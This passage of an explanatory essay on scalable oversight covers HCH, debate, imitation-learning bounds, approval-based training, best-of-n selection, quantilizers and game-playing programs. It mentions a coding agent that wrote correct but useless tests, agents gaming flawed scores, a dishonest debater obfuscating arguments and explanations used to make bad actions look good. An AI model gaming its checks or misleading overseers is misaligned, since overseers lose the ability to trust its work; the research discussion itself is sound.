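Hubinger proves in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* that HCH can go further and solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, even if the copies exchange only short messages. In the proof, the copies simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. A person who has to say what the machine is doing at step 1,000,000 asks copies about step 999,999, applies one line of the machine's rules, and replies. Those copies ask about step 999,998, and so on back to the start, which everyone knows. If the copies can also pass one another references to material too long to send, HCH can solve any problem that a computer can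 solve at all.

These results assume a person who never makes a mistake and can follow a polynomial-time procedure on a question of any length. Real people can solve small cases of very hard problems but could never multiply a trillion numbers, which complexity theory counts as easy. More importantly, the proofs can use a different algorithm in place of the person for each problem, so the person already knows how to divide it. Halving the range is easy once someone has thought of it, but the theorems don't cover how anyone thinks of it. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and do not expect practical AI to solve everything in PSPACE. Still, the results give good reason to think that a large enough group can solve a problem even if each member can hold only a little of it in mind, provided someone knows how to divide it.

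A person may be unable to find the right subquestions. Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage here, because a model trained to win will search for the decisive question even if no person would have thought of it. Developers could add the same feature to amplification by training the model that generates the questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, so that it searches for good questions instead of copying a person's.

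The original theoretical result for debate required the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the theory more realistic by giving new rules under which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who can simulate exponentially many. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano identified a weakness in debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it, a debater with the wrong answer can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short reply. Amplification may face a similar difficulty if a tree of plausible steps leads to a false conclusion and nobody can find the bad step.

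### People who work for one day

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people can always divide a problem in this way. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagines agents who each work for only one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and bright enough to understand algebra by evening. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing the full matrix of them. He chose this example because no everyday analogy explains the method well enough for an engineer to use it, and someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of such an analogy anyway.

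Yudkowsky allows that the agents could succeed by carrying out, one instruction at a time, a powerful AI program that none of them understands, but then the program would be doing the inventing. Hubinger's proof describes this kind of arrangement, so it cannot answer the objection. It shows that people can carry out any computation together, but Yudkowsky's question is how they would come up with the right one.

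Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle this was to run the experiment on simpler tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected such systems to do things that seemed to him even harder than Yudkowsky's example. He thought their real disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which their predictions would differ. Ought set out to gather evidence of this kind.

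Christiano had already posed a similar puzzle in 2016, when he asked how people who had never encountered calculus, and who had one day each, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them would ever understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across a great many people who could still write correct sentences about it. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

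A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass references to one another's work, but said that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. A beginner could apply a single rule of calculus from a table, and a large group of beginners could complete a long derivation that way, but it is much harder to see which of them would realize that a particular derivation was worth attempting.

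Yudkowsky's other objection concerns safety. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. He argues that a person's good intentions can guide only what that person understands. If thousands of decent people each handle a fragment of a plan and nobody sees where it leads, their decency doesn't make the plan good. Even if the group exceeded human ability, it might lose the protection that made human-sized steps attractive.

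Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argues that a system becomes dangerous because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing, and he hopes to start with agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing it. He also accepts that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful search without realizing it. His reply therefore depends on finding ways to combine agents without producing such searches, and the exchange left that problem open.

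Yudkowsky also questions whether repetition can keep producing better answers. He describes a neural network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it thinks. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 rounds of thinking, let that network think for longer, and repeat. If the original network would eventually stop improving with more thinking, this procedure will too, because no outside score shows which moves are better. Christiano accepts the general point and says that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long.

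He doesn't consider this a serious limitation, because he expects people with unlimited time to reach good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. They could check every step repeatedly and follow up every promising idea. On this view, iterated amplification has a ceiling, but it is very far above what anyone has achieved in an ordinary lifetime.

Christiano extends this confidence to people who each have only a short time, which is harder to accept. Someone who thinks for a thousand years keeps what they learn, including skills and impressions they could not put into words. People who work in a chain for a day each can pass on only what they can write down and the next person can absorb within their own day. Yudkowsky says he would be less worried about a civilization of long-lived Christianos, but he understood Christiano to be planning on single days because training needs many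 examples, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month.

There may also be reasoning that no group of people could follow, however much time they had. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them. Hubinger's example is sudden insight. If some tasks require insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, an agent trained to imitate the tree will fall short on those tasks.

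### Clear steps and an opaque whole

Even when the method works, a person may recognize every step without understanding the result. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference. They agree that one mathematical object is the "left adjoint" of another, that the second object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can conclude that the first object is unique without knowing what a left adjoint is. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking statements whose words they don't understand.

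They also consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Such a judge can still reach the right verdict in theory, but may make more mistakes in practice because they never see the whole argument. The coding agent that wrote correct but useless tests exploited a similar gap.

Distillation then removes the steps. Training uses H's subquestions only to produce answers for X to learn, and Christiano and colleagues write that X "might end up solving the task in a totally different way" from H. They want to allow this because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A trained X might look at two transit designs and immediately say which is better. An inspector could ask X about ridership and maintenance costs and check whether the replies support its choice, but X may not have considered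 either factor when choosing.

When developers train X by imitation, its target is still the answer that H and the copies would have given. Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications to use the amplified system as a source of reward instead. X could then search for answers that H and the copies rate highly, including ones they would never have produced. Christiano prefers this form of distillation. In his comments on the 2020 reader's guide, he says that a person without AI help would then have no idea what the agent was doing, so the person and the AI have to judge it together.

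In *Humans Consulting HCH* he points out that neither of the two forms can be more capable than its underlying learning algorithm. He guesses that the imitating form probably falls short of what that algorithm could otherwise achieve, while the form that maximizes the amplified overseer's approval probably does not.

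## What can be proved about copying, approval and search

Theorems about simple decision problems partly support Christiano's guess that approval gets more out of a learning algorithm than imitation does. They cover tasks with a fixed number of steps, where a policy's value is its average total reward. They show how much worse a copy may perform than its demonstrator, and when training on approval can make an agent outperform an expert. Real training violates the assumptions behind these proofs, some of them badly.

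### How errors build up in a copy

Suppose a copy of a skilled driver takes the wrong action in one in 1,000 of the situations that the driver normally meets. Over a trip of 100 steps, that is a tenth of a mistake on average. But one mistake may leave the car at the edge of the road, where the driver never went and the copy has no example to follow. The copy may then keep making mistakes until the trip ends.

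Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this loss that grows with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations the expert visits and T the number of steps, and suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

One factor of T appears because a longer task gives more chances for a first mistake, and the other because more steps can go wrong after it. For the driver, the bound on extra cost is 10 out of a possible 100. On a trip of 1,000 steps, it rises to 1,000, which is the most the trip could cost, so the bound is uninformative.

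Some tasks really do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a program that predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. In training it always sees the correct previous symbol, but afterwards it has to work from its own output, so one mistake leads to others. The expected number of mistakes can reach

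T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 symbols, that comes to about 4.7 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the copy drive and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the copy, and repeat. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the copy reaches, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can steer back from the edge of the road within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the trip, but when a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and asking the expert gains nothing. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms that asking the expert cannot improve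 on behavior cloning in the worst case.

Plain behavior cloning often deserves a better reputation than the T² bound gives it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that

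value of the expert − value of the copy ≤ 8R ln(2M/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward possible in the task, M is the number of policies that training could choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and the number of steps doesn't appear in it. If success earns a reward of 1 and there are a million candidate policies, then with 95 percent confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the copy's success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, however many steps the task takes.

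The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The copy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. A run without any disagreement loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most R. Training with the logarithmic loss limits the share of runs that contain a disagreement. The older bound is correct, but it allows for the worst case, in which a given number of errors is spread so that a single early error ruins each of many runs.

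The theorem requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the copy use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the copy needed a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies would grow with the length of the task, and so would the bound. If the task gives a reward at every step, R grows in proportion to T. Experts who vary their actions are also harder to copy, and when the task gives a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with T². People do vary their actions, so the most favorable version of the result assumes an unusually consistent expert.

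Continuous actions are another difficulty. A copy never turns a robot arm's joint to exactly the angle the expert would choose, so the two disagree on every run, and a bound based on the chance of disagreement becomes useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help. This too is a worst-case result. When Foster and colleagues trained copies to control a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the copies' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

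These results all limit how far a copy falls below its demonstrator, but none guarantees that it will do better. Foster and colleagues do not even assume that the demonstrator is good. As the number of demonstrations grows, the copy's behavior and reward approach the demonstrator's, so the demonstrator's performance is a provable ceiling for exact imitation. A model that always takes its most likely action can exceed that ceiling by leaving out the scattered errors of imperfect experts, but it then no longer reproduces what they do.

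### What approval adds

Agreement with an expert can be the wrong goal even when the learner only needs to perform as well as the expert. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car learning to drive near a cliff. If the car goes over the edge immediately, it can then easily agree with the expert, who goes straight from then on. A method that counts all disagreements equally may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

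Their alternative, AggreVaTe, scores each action by how well the expert does after taking over. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries an action, then the expert finishes the trip. The developers record the total penalty over the rest of the trip and train the learner to choose actions that keep it low. Driving off the cliff now scores very badly because even an expert can't recover from it.

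MONA uses a related idea, except that the overseer predicts how useful an action will be instead of waiting to see. In each situation s, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces the second term with the rewards the agent later collects.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective can improve on imitation. Let V(s) be the total reward an expert would earn on average from situation s onward. Suppose the overseer's approval for an action equals the average value of V in the situation it leads to. The two terms then add up to the value of taking action a once and letting the expert do everything afterwards, which is usually written Q(s, a). An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q earns at least as much as the expert, whatever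 situation it starts from. The proof replaces the expert's decisions with the agent's, one at a time:

1. The agent could always pick the expert's own action, which would earn V(s). It picks the action with the highest Q, so if the agent makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest, they earn at least V(s).
2. Now let the agent make the second decision as well. The same reasoning applies to the situation it has reached, so the total cannot fall.
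3. Continue until the agent makes every decision. The total has never fallen, so the agent working alone earns at least V(s).

In symbols, with r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards the agent collects and E for the average over what might happen,

V(s₁) ≤ E[r₁ + V(s₂)] ≤ E[r₁ + r₂ + V(s₃)] ≤ … ≤ value of the agent from s₁

This is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in Sutton and Barto's textbook. If the agent reaches a situation where some action has a higher Q than the expert's action, it does strictly better than the expert from there. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe imitation as a zero-step improvement on the expert and this kind of approval as a one-step improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes over the full horizon and isn't tied to any expert.

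They also prove that if the overseer's approval reflects the value of perfect play, the agent plays perfectly, so the objective itself doesn't impose a ceiling. The result is less encouraging in practice, because the overseer would already have to know what perfect play is worth in every situation.

Lengthening the horizon doesn't always help, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that counts only the next reward earns 91, while an agent that counts two rewards earns −91, because the choice that looks best over two steps leads to a bad outcome later. Perfect optimization over the full horizon always does at least as well as optimization over any shorter one, but an intermediate horizon can do worse than a horizon of one step.

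### Left, right and sacrifice

An invented game shows how much one step of improvement can miss. The player can open with "left", "right" or "sacrifice". The expert always plays "left" and earns 5, but would earn 7 by playing "right". "Sacrifice" loses 1 and leads to a position with a follow-up worth 20, but the expert would overlook it and take 2.

| Opening move | Total if the expert finishes the game | Total if the agent from round one finishes it |
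|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 5 |
| Right | 7 | 7 |
| Sacrifice | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 20 = 19 |

An agent that imitates the expert plays left and earns 5. An agent given one round of approval based on the expert's value plays right and earns 7. It turns down the sacrifice because the expert would fail to exploit it. An agent that searches over complete games finds the sacrifice and earns 19.

A second round of approval can reach 19 as well. In the first round the agent learned to open with "right", but it also learned to take 20 instead of 2 after a sacrifice, a choice that needs no foresight. If the overseer now bases approval on how this improved agent would finish the game, the sacrifice is worth 19 and the agent plays it. In a game of k moves, k perfect rounds always lead to the best play, because each round corrects one more move, counting back from the end. Iterated amplification has the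 same pattern, since each round begins with an overseer who has better help than before.

However, the overseer has to correctly value play that no person has demonstrated. Even in the first round, the expert has only ever played left, so the 7 for "right" must come from the overseer's understanding of the game. In the second round, the overseer has to expect the agent to find a follow-up that the expert would have missed. The agent will choose the sacrifice only if the overseer thinks the resulting position is worth more than 8. If the overseer values it at 2, because that is all they could get from it themselves, the agent stays at 7 however many rounds follow.

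The overseer could discover the true value by letting the agent play on and watching the result. But approval would then depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out because it lets the agent benefit from tricks nobody understands, as happened in one of their experiments. If the overseer measured the results in every round, the procedure would amount to reinforcement learning on outcomes, and it would reach 19 for the same reason.

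The agent could instead show the overseer the follow-up before making the sacrifice. Many players who would miss a good move can see that it is good once someone points it out. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that an agent could also use them to make a bad action look good. How far an agent can surpass its overseer through approval therefore depends heavily on how many of the best moves have an explanation the overseer can check.

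The theorem also assumes that the overseer makes no errors, which real overseers do. Suppose each rating may be wrong by up to e. The agent may then choose an action that the overseer rated too high over one rated too low, losing up to 2e at that step. This can happen at every step, so over T steps the agent might end up as much as 2eT below the expert. With errors of up to 0.1 and 100 steps, the loss could reach 20. The guarantee for AggreVaTe includes a similar term. After enough training, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most T times the learner's average error in choosing low-cost actions.

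The theorem also assumes perfect optimization, meaning that the agent finds the highest-rated action in every situation. In the invented game, this includes the position after a sacrifice, which never arises when either the expert or the agent from round one plays normally. An agent trained only on ordinary games would never practice the follow-up, so the second round could not build on it. Developers would have to make the agent explore moves that currently look bad.

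An agent may also be unable to carry out the best action even after practicing it. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same destination, a short, narrow one with cliffs on either side and a long, safe one. The expert drives the short road well, so taking it gets a high rating. A learner that cannot steer as precisely follows the rating and eventually falls off, even though it could have driven the long road safely. The rating was accurate only for a driver as good as the expert. An overseer can avoid this by rating each step on how the agent, rather than the expert, would continue, as Farquhar and colleagues generally recommend, but the overseer then has to know the agent's weaknesses.

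### Choosing among human-like attempts

Another way to combine imitation with search is best-of-n sampling. A policy makes n independent attempts at a task, each one that a person might have made, and the developers keep the one that a scorer ranks highest. For example, a coding assistant might write 1,000 versions of a function in the style of ordinary programmers and keep one that passes the tests.

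Suppose a human-like policy succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and the scorer always recognizes a success. The chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so best-of-1,000 succeeds about 63 percent of the time. That is more than 600 times the success rate of a single try, without any further training of the policy.

The result stays fairly close to human behavior by the measure used earlier for the block-stacking robot. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most

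ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 attempts this is ln(1,000) − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. The true divergence can be much smaller, although earlier papers treated the formula as exact. If a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, choosing the better answer from any number of attempts never produces a divergence above ln(2), or about 0.7 nats. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the divergence is about 3.7 nats if the scorer only separates successes from failures.

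Beirami and colleagues also give the probability that best-of-n returns a particular attempt y, assuming no two different attempts get the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single attempt scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

probability of y under best-of-n = F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

The difference between F(y) and G(y) is the original probability of y, so selection can make an attempt at most n times as likely as before. If the original policy never produces a successful attempt, F(y) and G(y) are equal for every successful y, and the probability of success stays at zero for any n. Selection therefore cannot produce anything better than the best attempt the policy could ever make.

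That ceiling may be well above typical human performance. The AlphaGo engineers put the odds of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. At those odds, just under 10 percent of batches of 1,000 moves proposed by a human-like player would include it, though the scorer would also have to rate it highly.

On a long task, best-of-n can require far too many attempts. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the human-like policy finds the right step one time in ten. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10²⁰, so best-of-n would need about 10²⁰ attempts to have a good chance of success. If the scorer can recognize a good step on its own, the developers can select after every step instead. With 44 tries per step, the policy finds the right step about 99 percent of the time and completes all 20 steps about 82 percent of the time, using 880 tries in total. This is the strongest mathematical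 argument for building superhuman results from human-sized steps, but it requires a person or program that can judge a step before the proof is finished.

### When the highest scores are misleading

Outside tasks with exact tests, the scorer makes mistakes, and a large enough n will find them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) separates the question of whether more attempts eventually make the chosen one worse from the question of when this begins. Rank attempts by score from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) now stand for the true value of an attempt at rank u, on average. The expected true value of best-of-n is

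V_n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts nearly all the weight on the top ranks. A scorer can therefore score almost every attempt correctly and still fail at large n.

For example, suppose an attempt's true value equals its rank by score, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 0.1 percent of attempts fool the scorer and are worth nothing. A single attempt is worth about 0.5 on average, best-of-10 about 0.90 and best-of-30 about 0.94. The value then falls, reaching about 0.37 at best-of-1,000, because with that many attempts the one with the highest score is usually one that fools the scorer.

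Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more cautious kind of selection called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions a person might take by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people choose each action. In the example above, a quantilizer that draws from the top 5 percent gets an average value of about 0.955, slightly more than best-of-n gets with any number of attempts, while one that draws from the top 0.1 percent gets zero. To choose q, developers would need to know roughly where the scorer stops being reliable, which Farquhar and colleagues argue is hard to judge. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead adds a penalty to best-of-n for straying from the original policy, chosen so that further attempts do no harm.

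Quantilizers come with a guarantee that takes one line to prove. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and C(a) a cost that the score leaves out, which is never negative. A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as a person does, so

expected cost ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] C(a) = (1/q) × expected cost for a person

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), drawing from the top 1 percent of actions does at most 100 times as much harm as drawing from the original distribution. If people cause some disaster once in a million actions, this quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. When q is 1, a quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches zero, it takes the best-scoring action that people ever take, so human behavior again sets its ceiling.

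*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds when the scorer may greatly overrate an action but cannot underrate one by more than a fixed amount. In the opposite case, where only overrating is limited, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee.

Carey then tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, people demonstrated how to control a one-legged hopping robot that was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the score measured only how far it leaned forward. The reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the best-scoring 1 percent of demonstrations did substantially better at the real task than an agent that imitated all of them. In the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers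 beat reinforcement learning but did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory predicted poorly where the method would help.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave badly in repeated games, and the 20-step proof shows one way a guarantee can weaken when an agent makes many choices in a row. A person would take the right step one time in ten, and so would almost never complete the proof. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth at each step would always complete it. But the factor of 10 applies again at each step, so the limit on cost for the whole sequence is 10²⁰ times the human cost.

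## Evidence from game-playing programs

Games allow an unusually clean comparison, because researchers can train the same neural network either to copy human moves or to win, and see which version plays better. They usually measure strength with Elo ratings or a similar system. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about 75 percent of the games between them. Each game has its own scale, so ratings are comparable only within one game.

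### AlphaGo's human-trained network

AlphaGo combined imitation, reinforcement learning and search, and its developers measured how much several of the parts contributed. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) began with about 30 million positions from online games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the amateur scale. They trained a policy network to predict the human move, and it was right 57 percent of the time on games it had not seen. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward only for winning. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games, which corresponds to a gain of at least 240 Elo points. Finally, they used the copy's games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

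During a game, AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one line at a time. Each line follows moves that have done well in the search so far or that the human-trained network considers likely. At the end of the line, the program estimates the winner in one of two ways, or averages them. It can ask the value network, or it can run a rollout, in which a very fast policy, also trained to predict human moves, plays the game to its end. After thousands of lines, the program plays the move it has explored most. In a tournament between different versions, the single-machine program got these ratings:

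| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| The same network, with search and the value network | 2,177 |
| The same network, with search and rollouts | 2,416 |
| The same network, with search, the value network and rollouts | 2,890 |

The network that only imitated people seems to have been weaker than the people it imitated. Two older programs in the tournament had known amateur ranks. Pachi was 2 dan and rated 1,298, and Crazy Stone was 6 dan and rated 1,929. On that scale, the network was roughly 3 or 4 dan, though its training games came from players of at least 6 dan.

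Search with rollouts added about 900 points, even though both its networks had learned only from human moves. This supports Christiano's view that many human-like steps combined can far exceed a single one. But the search also used the rules of Go to determine who won each rollout. It combined human-like moves and kept those that led to simulated wins, so it was already a form of outcome search.

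The policy network trained to win was stronger on its own than the one trained on human games, but AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network guided which moves its search examined. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

The full AlphaGo program had about the same rating as Fan Hui, the European champion, and a larger version running on many machines beat him 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players normally keep to the third and fourth. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who was at the match, found the move strange at first and then beautiful, and said he had never seen a person play it. Lee later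 said the move had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative.

AlphaGo's search could find such a move even though its human-trained network gave it a very low probability. The search adds a bonus to each move's estimated value, which ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In the version that played Fan Hui, the bonus for a move not yet tried was 5P√n, where P is the network's probability for the move and n is the number of lines already explored from the position. For a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bonus is 0.05 after 10,000 lines and 0.5 after a million. Imitating human play therefore makes the search try an unlikely move later, but doesn't rule it out. Once the search has tried the move, the results increasingly outweigh the network's probability.

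### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. In each position, the program explored 1,600 lines in about 0.4 seconds, and this search usually found stronger moves than its neural network chose alone. The developers trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then guided a better search, so the procedure repeated the policy improvement described earlier.

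For comparison, the developers trained a network with the same architecture on games by human amateurs. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0 percent. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Its network also predicted the winners of the professional games with less error, so it was apparently better at judging which positions were good.

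Playing less like a person doesn't necessarily make a program stronger. Among the original AlphaGo's human-trained networks, small gains in predicting human moves brought large gains in strength. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, chose the same move as professionals 51.3 percent of the time, more often than the three-day version did. Its advantage over professionals came from the positions where it chose a different move.

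The comparison has a weakness as evidence for a ceiling, because a ceiling would limit imitation even with unlimited data, and the data here was limited. The original AlphaGo had about 160,000 amateur games to imitate, while AlphaGo Zero generated millions of its own. More games by better players would presumably have helped the imitator.

Another result from the same paper partly answers this. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, but its network had a rating of only 3,055 when it played without search. The network had learned largely by copying the search's choices across 29 million games, and the developers could generate as many examples as they wanted. A network that copies a search but plays without one apparently loses much of what the search gains by looking ahead, however many examples it trains on.

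Imitation did not hold back AlphaGo Master, which began by copying human moves and went on to learn from winning. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games and had a rating of 4,858. Master used the same learning algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used some board features that people had designed by hand. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11, but the two programs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from starting with human games. Demis Hassabis and Silver wrote that AlphaGo Zero's technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", as Scientific American reported, but Master had already passed those limits after starting from human knowledge.

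### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is much harder to learn by trial and error. Players gather resources, build an army and command hundreds of units in real time, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate people. They used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, then 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

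Reinforcement learning then continued for 44 days in what the developers called a league. The main agents played against themselves, a growing collection of past versions, and agents trained to find their weaknesses. The league prevented an agent from forgetting how to beat one strategy as it learned to beat another.

The developers tested AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public ranking system. The agent trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84 percent of ranked players. The final agent was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked players. Faster clicking cannot explain the improvement, because the developers limited how many actions the agent could take per minute.

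The imitator was about 2,500 points weaker than the players whose games it was trained on last. This gap is larger than in Go, but the developers wanted this stage to produce an agent with varied strategies, so the agent probably wasn't the strongest imitator they could have built.

AlphaStar also gives the best evidence against relying on outcome search alone. In shorter experiments on a simplified version of the task, the developers varied how much human data the agent used:

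| Training | Test rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following strategies from human games as well | 1,540 |

Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. Flying units might be better, but the agent would have to build them and learn to use them through thousands of correct decisions. Its first attempts lose, so training discourages them. The agent can learn from human games that the strategy exists and roughly how to carry it out. In this experiment, keeping the agent close to human play made it stronger, though an agent without human data might have caught up with far more training.

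### Exact rewards and cheap practice

Outcome reward works unusually well in games, partly because the rules define winning exactly and partly because a program can play practice games very quickly. AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules, so it could compute the position after any move without playing it. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A transit planner who has to wait ten years to see how a system turns out can't practice this way.

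Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain a further advantage of two-player games in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. When one player's gain is the other's loss, well-designed self-play converges on a strategy that does not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee disappears when players benefit from cooperating, because two copies of a program can develop habits that work well with each other but fail with everyone else.

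These experiments also compare only the two extremes, rewarding a program for copying a person and rewarding it for winning the game. Nobody trained AlphaGo on the approval of a strong player who could examine each move with a program's help. The results are good evidence about imitation, but they don't show how much better than an imitator a program trained on approval could play.

### A vote among weak chess players

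An imitator can beat its teachers when the teachers make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with small transformers that learned chess by predicting records of games on the website Lichess, one character at a time. The researchers didn't show the models a board or tell them the rules. A model forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers limited the training games to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500.

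A model assigns a probability to each move, and a setting called the temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with its predicted probability. A lower temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a temperature of 0.1 changes probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent to about 79, 21 and 1 percent. When the temperature is close to zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move.

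The model's probability for a move is roughly the share of players who would have chosen it, so at very low temperature the model plays the move most of them favor, as if they had voted. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, which is the probability that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, and with 101, about 98 percent.

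Voting does not correct errors that everyone makes. If the three judges always agree, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, the same as each judge. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose half the positions contain a common trap, and each judge is right 30 percent of the time in those positions and 90 percent of the time in the rest. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority of three is right only 59.4 percent of the time. A very large crowd would do worse, at about 50 percent, because it would almost always fall into the trap.

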